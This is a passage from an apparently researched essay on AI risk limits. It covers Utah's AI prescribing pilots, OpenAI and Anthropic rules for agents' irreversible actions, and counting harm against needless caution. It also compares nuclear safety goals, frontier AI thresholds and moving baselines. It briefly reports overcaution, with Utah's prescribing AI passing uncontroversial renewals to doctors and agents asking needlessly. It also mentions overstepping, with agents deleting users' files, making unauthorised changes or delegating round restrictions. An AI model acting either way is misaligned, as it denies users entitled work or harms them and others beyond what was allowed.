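To reach the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with the physicians and no serious adverse events.

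The plan addresses the weakness in Armstrong and Levinstein's exempted message. The AI affects the patient's skin through its prescription, so physicians check the prescription first. The pilot also allows only a narrow range of prescriptions. The wrong cream might irritate a patient's face but is unlikely to do much worse.

The pilot has too few patients to show that serious harm is rare. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If the next 500 have none either, it could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, which would be high for an acne cream. Most of the evidence that the treatments are safe must therefore come from their use by human doctors. When it announced the pilot, the company called acne treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". The pilot mainly tests whether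 the AI chooses among these treatments as doctors would.

The agreement target is also a fairly rough test. If physicians would reject 10 percent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in a sample of 100. The result may also overstate the AI's performance, because the physicians see its choice before they make their own, and one who would have prescribed something else may accept the suggestion as good enough.

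Doctors don't always agree with one another, and whether a 95 percent target is strict or lenient depends on how often they do. The first stage could help settle this, because two physicians review each prescription independently. If they agree 99 percent of the time, an AI that they accept 95 percent of the time is noticeably worse than a colleague. If they agree only 90 percent of the time, the target may be higher than a human doctor could reach. Publishing the physicians' agreement rate would give the state a measured background rate to compare the AI with.

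Utah has set a stricter target where a mistake could do more damage. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes a pilot in which an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients. Physicians check the first 250 renewals beforehand and must agree with more than 98 percent of them, which allows at most four rejections. They review the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI immediately hands the patient over to a clinician if there is any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

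Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the acne company's pilot lasts 12 months, and its exemption covers only the services in the approved proposal. The company also can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. That liability gives it a reason to stay careful in the third stage, when physicians no longer see most prescriptions. The state's written approval matters too, because the company earns more by moving ahead and so shouldn't decide for itself when it is ready.

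Some doctors want a harder test before an AI prescribes at all. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said Utah had, in an earlier pilot, in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose this, but they want the systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations. An examination could cover rare conditions that might not appear among 600 acne patients, which is a good reason to use one as well as a staged pilot.

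Loosening review in stages works for acne because the AI handles many similar cases and most problems appear within weeks. It wouldn't work for the asteroid, which people have to deflect on the first attempt. For a task like that, the only useful review is one of the plan by people who can check the calculations and don't depend on the AI's developer.

### What developers tell their agents to do

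Developers can't arrange a state pilot for every task that users give a general-purpose agent, so they write rules about when the agent should act and when it should stop and ask. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition calls for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

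An agent that asked about every detail would be useless, so the rules have to leave it some freedom. OpenAI says it expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a new edition, says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the new edition's five values, minimising harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

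In an example from the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed (Cornelißen, 2026, in the German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). More generally, the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly.

Some invented figures show why this is sensible. An agent should ask when:

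chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is about to pay a €2,000 bill on which the bank details have changed, and 1 in 50 such changes is fraudulent. The expected loss from paying without asking is €40, more than a short phone call costs. If the details haven't changed and the chance of fraud is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 2 cents, and the agent should pay without asking. If the bank let the user cancel a payment within a day, the agent could pay at once and send a notice, because the payment would be reversible. The expected loss must include losses to other people, or an agent would be too willing to risk a colleague's files to save its user a minute.

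Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new spec with the old line by line. OpenAI has moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the "user" level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

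The change is reasonable for the user's own property. Somebody who wants an old laptop wiped shouldn't have to argue for it. The change is harder to defend when the side effects fall on someone else, since one user can't waive another person's protection. OpenAI still has root-level rules against serious harms, but a colleague's lost spreadsheet probably isn't serious enough for those rules to apply.

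Another rule, now at the root level, is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a good rule because agents can be wrong about being tested. An agent that deletes a database whenever it is 99 percent sure the database is fake would, if its confidence is accurate, destroy a real one about once in every 100 such cases. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all of an action's effects, since it makes little sense to treat only the side effects as real.

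Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction that models shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. AUP has this kind of loophole, because an agent can build a second agent whose abilities don't add to the penalty. A developer can train and test models for compliance with a written rule, even though the rule doesn't close the loophole in AUP's formula.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to be especially careful with potentially destructive actions, and says that pausing for a person's confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. It also suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working on long tasks, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, because waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time. It treats excessive caution as a real downside too. Mowshowitz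 says the two companies differ in method, with OpenAI writing principles and rules of action and Anthropic putting more emphasis on character and virtue.

Neither company gives a number in these rules. "Extra care" could mean one wrong deletion in 1,000 or one in a million, so anyone who wants to know whether an agent is careful enough has to measure what it does.

### Counting harm and needless caution

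OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But the score combines honesty, the handling of sensitive topics and many other things, so it can't show how often an agent stops for no good reason or does harm that nobody asked for.

The office test from October 2026 comes closer, because it counted both unauthorised changes and ambiguous requests that agents acted on without asking. An agent could reduce both counts to zero by asking about everything. To detect that, a test must also include clear requests that an agent should carry out at once, and count how often the agent asks anyway.

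Utah's first AI prescribing pilot shows that too much caution can be a problem. The pilot began in January 2026 and uses Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI doesn't issue new prescriptions, handle addictive substances or change treatment plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, thought the system had been overly cautious and had often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

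Some people would call those decisions controversial. The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", and one critic said that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. Utah has also removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the list that the AI may renew, in response to safety concerns. An AI can evidently make too many referrals for some medicines and have too much freedom with others. To count needless referrals, somebody has to decide which were needless, ideally by having doctors judge a sample without knowing what the AI did.

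An invented comparison shows why a developer needs both counts. Two agents each face 1,000 actions, of which 20 would do harm.

| | Careful agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful actions among those requests | 18 | 12 |
| Needless requests | 82 | 8 |
| Harmful actions taken without asking | 2 | 8 |

If the person who reviews the requests never makes a mistake, the careful agent prevents six more harmful actions but causes 80 more interruptions. It is the better choice if one harmful action is worse than about 13 interruptions. Losing a database nearly always is, but misfiling an email may not be.

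Reviewers make mistakes, though, and probably make more when most requests are needless. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful actions among 20 requests, but only 60 percent among 100. The careful agent's reviewer then stops 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 harmful actions and the bold agent's reviewer stops 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, so the careful agent's 80 extra requests stop no additional harmful actions. A developer can measure its reviewers' attentiveness by occasionally inserting requests they should reject and recording how often they approve them.

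## Many small risks and a changing background

An agent can meet a strict limit on every task and still do a great deal of harm in total if enough people use it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each of them gave an agent ten tasks a week, and each task had a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm, the 12 billion tasks would cause about 12,000 harms a week, or about 620,000 a year. A medical study that exposed each of 500 participants to the same risk would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of harming anyone.

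Whether 12,000 harms a week is too many depends on how serious they are. If each is an hour's lost work, the total is tiny compared with the value of 12 billion tasks, but nobody would accept 12,000 deaths a week.

A regulator can set a limit on total harm and work out the acceptable rate per task from it. If the limit is 12 serious harms a week, the rate has to stay below 1 in a billion, and it has to halve whenever usage doubles. By the rule of thumb used earlier for drugs and cars, showing such a low rate takes about 3 billion tasks without a serious harm. The users in this example could produce that evidence in less than two days, provided somebody checks the tasks and the failures are independent of one another.

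### When copies fail together

Copies of one model don't fail independently. They learned the same habits in training, so a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. The deleted home directories are a small example, since most of the deletions came from the same mistake with temporary folders.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, one in each department, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of wiping its department's files. If the agents fail independently, the company loses one department's files about every 100 days. Now suppose they fail only when a particular kind of faulty software update reaches all of them. The company then loses every department's files on the same day, about once every 270 years on average. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the company can't carry on by borrowing what it needs from other departments.

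A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety if failures share a trigger, because this company should then expect ten years without a loss anyway. If failures were independent, it would expect about 36 losses in that time, so having none would be excellent evidence that the agents were safer than it thought.

Checks have the same problem. If two agents each miss 1 error in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000. If the second agent is a copy of the first, it may miss the same errors, in which case the check adds nothing. A different model would probably be a better check, and so would a simple program that blocks any deletion without a backup. The developer can also release each update to 1 percent of users first, which helps if a flaw shows up quickly but not if it stays hidden until some event affects everyone at once.

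### Small effects on one river

Armstrong and Levinstein noticed a related problem with impact measures. A series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

Imagine 1,000 farms beside a river, each with an AI that decides how much water to take. Each AI compares the world with and without its own decisions and finds that it reduces the river's flow by a thousandth, which is well within its limit, but together they drain the river.

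Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. This should stop an AI from leaving part of a harmful plan for another to finish. But it wouldn't save the river, because each farm's AI would go on taking its thousandth as if the other farms weren't there. In their asteroid example, two AIs that ignore each other have, by design, an enormous joint effect. They call the suggestion "a patch for a particular issue" and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be long before it is safe.

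The farms need a limit on the water they take together, which somebody then has to divide among them.

### The nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the risk a power plant adds for people living nearby. It adopted two numerical goals in 1986 and hasn't changed them since, according to the NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in any other accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

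Suppose that 50 people in 100,000 die in accidents each year, which is a realistic figure for the US. The first goal then allows the plant to add:

0.1% × 50 / 100,000 = 0.05 / 100,000, or 1 in 2 million a year

If 2,000 people live within a mile, that is one death in 1,000 years on average.

Like the minimal-risk standard, this goal is set relative to the risks of ordinary life, but it allows only a thousandth of the ordinary risk. A stricter limit makes sense here because the neighbours are exposed for as long as they live there, they haven't agreed to the risk as a research volunteer has, and the plant is only one of many things that might harm them. One source that matched the whole background risk would double it, while it would take 1,000 sources at 0.1 percent each to do the same. The NRC reasoned that people near a plant would have no special concern about a risk this small, though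 it didn't consider every larger risk significant.

The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed out in 1985 that the cancer goal limits the risk to an individual regardless of how many people are affected. If 2 people in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the goal allows an extra risk of 1 in 500,000. A plant with 5,000 people within ten miles could then cause one cancer death in a century, and a plant with 500,000 could cause one every year. An AI company that copied this goal could meet it for each of a billion users and still cause thousands of deaths.

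The Commission's separate goal for society as a whole is that the risk from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and shouldn't add significantly to other risks. The goal isn't numerical, but the advisory committee had proposed numerical limits in 1980. It cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and suggested that a nuclear plant should cause fewer than 2 cancer deaths for the same output, and never more than 10. This kind of limit ties the amount of harm allowed to the amount of useful output. The equivalent for AI would be to compare the harm from a million completed tasks with the harm people would do by completing them another way. Total harm could still grow, but only as AI completed more tasks.

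The committee also wanted rare accidents with many early deaths to count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents, and proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, an accident that killed 100 people would count as 100^1.2, or about 250 deaths. The 1986 goals don't include this weighting, but a similar one would suit copies of a model that fail together. The committee later advised that no single issue should use up more than about 10 percent of a goal. This limit would also work well for AI, because it leaves room for failures nobody has thought of.

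Such goals depend on risk estimates that can change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised that to twice as likely. The NRC uses the goals as a guide to whether its rules are adequate, and they can't be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The goals also cover only deaths. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that contaminated land can be a major harm, as it was after Chernobyl, but the Commission has never set a goal for it.

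### Risk limits for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers similar limits for the most capable general-purpose systems. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a regulator might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

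Other industries already have such numbers. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, which leaves a wide range in between for judgement.

Koessler and colleagues don't think estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, so they recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, which specify the model abilities that trigger extra safeguards.

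For example, suppose a regulator will accept one extra successful biological attack in 1,000 years, and experts think 50 groups attempt one each year (both numbers are invented). The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 in 100,000 (0.001 / 50). The developer works out which abilities would help a group that much, such as finding out why a laboratory step keeps failing, and adds safeguards before it releases any model with those abilities. If there are really 500 groups, the developer has set the threshold ten times too high.

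A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, once a model is ready, that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues think it is ultimately most legitimate for regulators to choose the limit, because choosing it means weighing harms to some people against benefits to others.

Governments and companies have so far mostly adopted the capability part. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capability. The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no number. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The risks it covers include a model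 materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates how likely most of these harms are, but its risk tiers describe abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and don't specify what probability of 50 deaths would be too high.

A threshold of 50 deaths in a "single incident" can miss harms that are small and numerous. A model could contribute to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 separate incidents without reaching it. A limit on each release has a similar gap. If each of 20 models raises the chance of a biological attack by 0.01 percentage points, the total increase could be 0.2 points, even though every developer kept to its limit.

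### The natural extinction rate

Human extinction, the gravest harm, has no past cases to use as a reference. But humans have survived for a long time, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use that record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to put an upper limit on the natural risk. The limit covers asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural dangers, including unknown ones, but not dangers that people created.

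If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about 10 percent, so the risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10 percent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

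One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Even if our ancestors faced a high risk and were lucky, we would still see an unbroken record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that under a high risk, the survivors would mostly be those who became capable of science unusually quickly, so their record would be short. In their simplest model, allowing for this survivor bias less than doubles the estimated limits. The reply fails if becoming capable of science always takes nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

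One advantage of using the natural extinction rate as a reference for AI is that no developer can raise it. It also helps put estimates in proportion. Someone who thinks AI carries a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction thinks it is at least 14 times as dangerous as all of nature, based on the highest estimate of the natural rate.

The case for using the natural extinction rate as a limit is much weaker. The figures are upper bounds, so a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year might be many times the real natural risk. People also haven't accepted that risk in exchange for a benefit, as parents do when they let a child ride a bicycle. They live with the risk from asteroids because they have had no choice, and they would deflect one if they could. The risk from AI would also add to the natural risk, unless AI reduced it. With 8 billion people alive, an added risk of 1 in 870,000 a year means about 9,000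 expected deaths a year, not counting the loss of people who would have been born later. If the limit were 0.1 percent of the natural rate, following the nuclear goals, it would be 1 in 870 million a year.

A developer couldn't show that it had met either limit. Learning from experience that the yearly risk is below 1 in 870,000 would take about 2.6 million years without an extinction. A regulator would have to rely on arguments about what the system can do, and so return to capability thresholds.

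A regulator could choose a higher reference by including nuclear war and other human-made dangers, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say no similar guarantee is possible for these. But then AI developers could impose more risk because governments had built more bombs. The same objection applies to using life in a war zone as the reference for research.

### When each release raises the reference

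Developers often judge a new model by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An ethics board makes the same subtraction when it ignores the risks of treatment patients would get anyway. But the existing tools include earlier AI models, so each release can raise the baseline for the next one.

Suppose an attacker using the tools of 2021 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and regulators allow each new model to raise that chance by 10 percent over the best tool already available. After 25 releases, the chance is about 11 times as high (1.1^25), although every release followed the rule. If regulators had instead compared each model with the tools of 2021, they would have stopped the second release.

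OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for severe risks, has references of both kinds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps a novice compared with the "baseline of tools available in 2021", wording it kept in its 2026 governance document. For AI that speeds up AI research, the reference is the pace of progress in 2024. If a model could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt development until it had suitable safeguards.

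Using 2024 as a fixed baseline makes a difference. If progress doubled in speed every year, after three years it would be eight times as fast as in 2024, which is past the fivefold threshold. A company that compared each year only with the one before would never reach the threshold, because it would always measure a twofold increase.

OpenAI uses a moving reference when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. When it announced the framework, it wrote that if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It could then loosen its safeguards only if it judged that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledged the change and stayed more protective than the rival.

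Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause in particular. OpenAI may have changed it since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Should the reference stay fixed?

There is a good argument for letting the reference move. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company prevents little by refusing to discuss the same chemistry, and its refusals hinder students and doctors. Safeguards also cost money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, so a company that adds safeguards could lose customers to one that doesn't, without making anybody safer.

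A fixed reference also becomes harder to use as it ages. To measure what a model adds to the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without any later AI, but most suitable people have already used such AI for years. Eventually every new model may be far above the 2021 level, and the comparison would then no longer help decide which models need the most protection.

But the argument for a moving reference depends on the danger already being fully available, which is often only partly true. An attacker may not know about the rival's model or may lack the skill to run it. A second model that is easier to use can reach people the first one didn't. The rival might also fix its model after others have loosened their safeguards in response to it.

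OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of the damage. If two companies both promise to stay more protective than the other, neither can use the other as an excuse to go lower. But a less careful third company that has made no such promise can bring both down to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed date. Otherwise, many increases can add up even though each is too small to count as meaningful. A company's own earlier models can also raise the reference level of risk, much as Facebook controlled what was ordinary in its News Feed.

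A moving reference is right for working out what a particular release adds, and therefore whether holding it back would help, but society should use a fixed reference to set the total risk it accepts. Suppose regulators decide that AI may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most half over the 2021 level, and one careless release doubles that chance. A careful company can then reasonably say that its own similar model adds almost nothing. The regulators should still treat the limit as broken, and act against the careless release instead of accepting the new level as normal.

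Regulators could also let the reference level move only downward. If better vaccines and stricter checks on orders for dangerous materials cut an attacker's chance of success to half the 2021 level, regulators could adopt the lower figure. Turner's rule for the paperclip budget works the same way, because the agent keeps the smallest unit of impact it has ever calculated. Without such a rule, AI developers could add enough risk to cancel out all the safety gained through other people's work.
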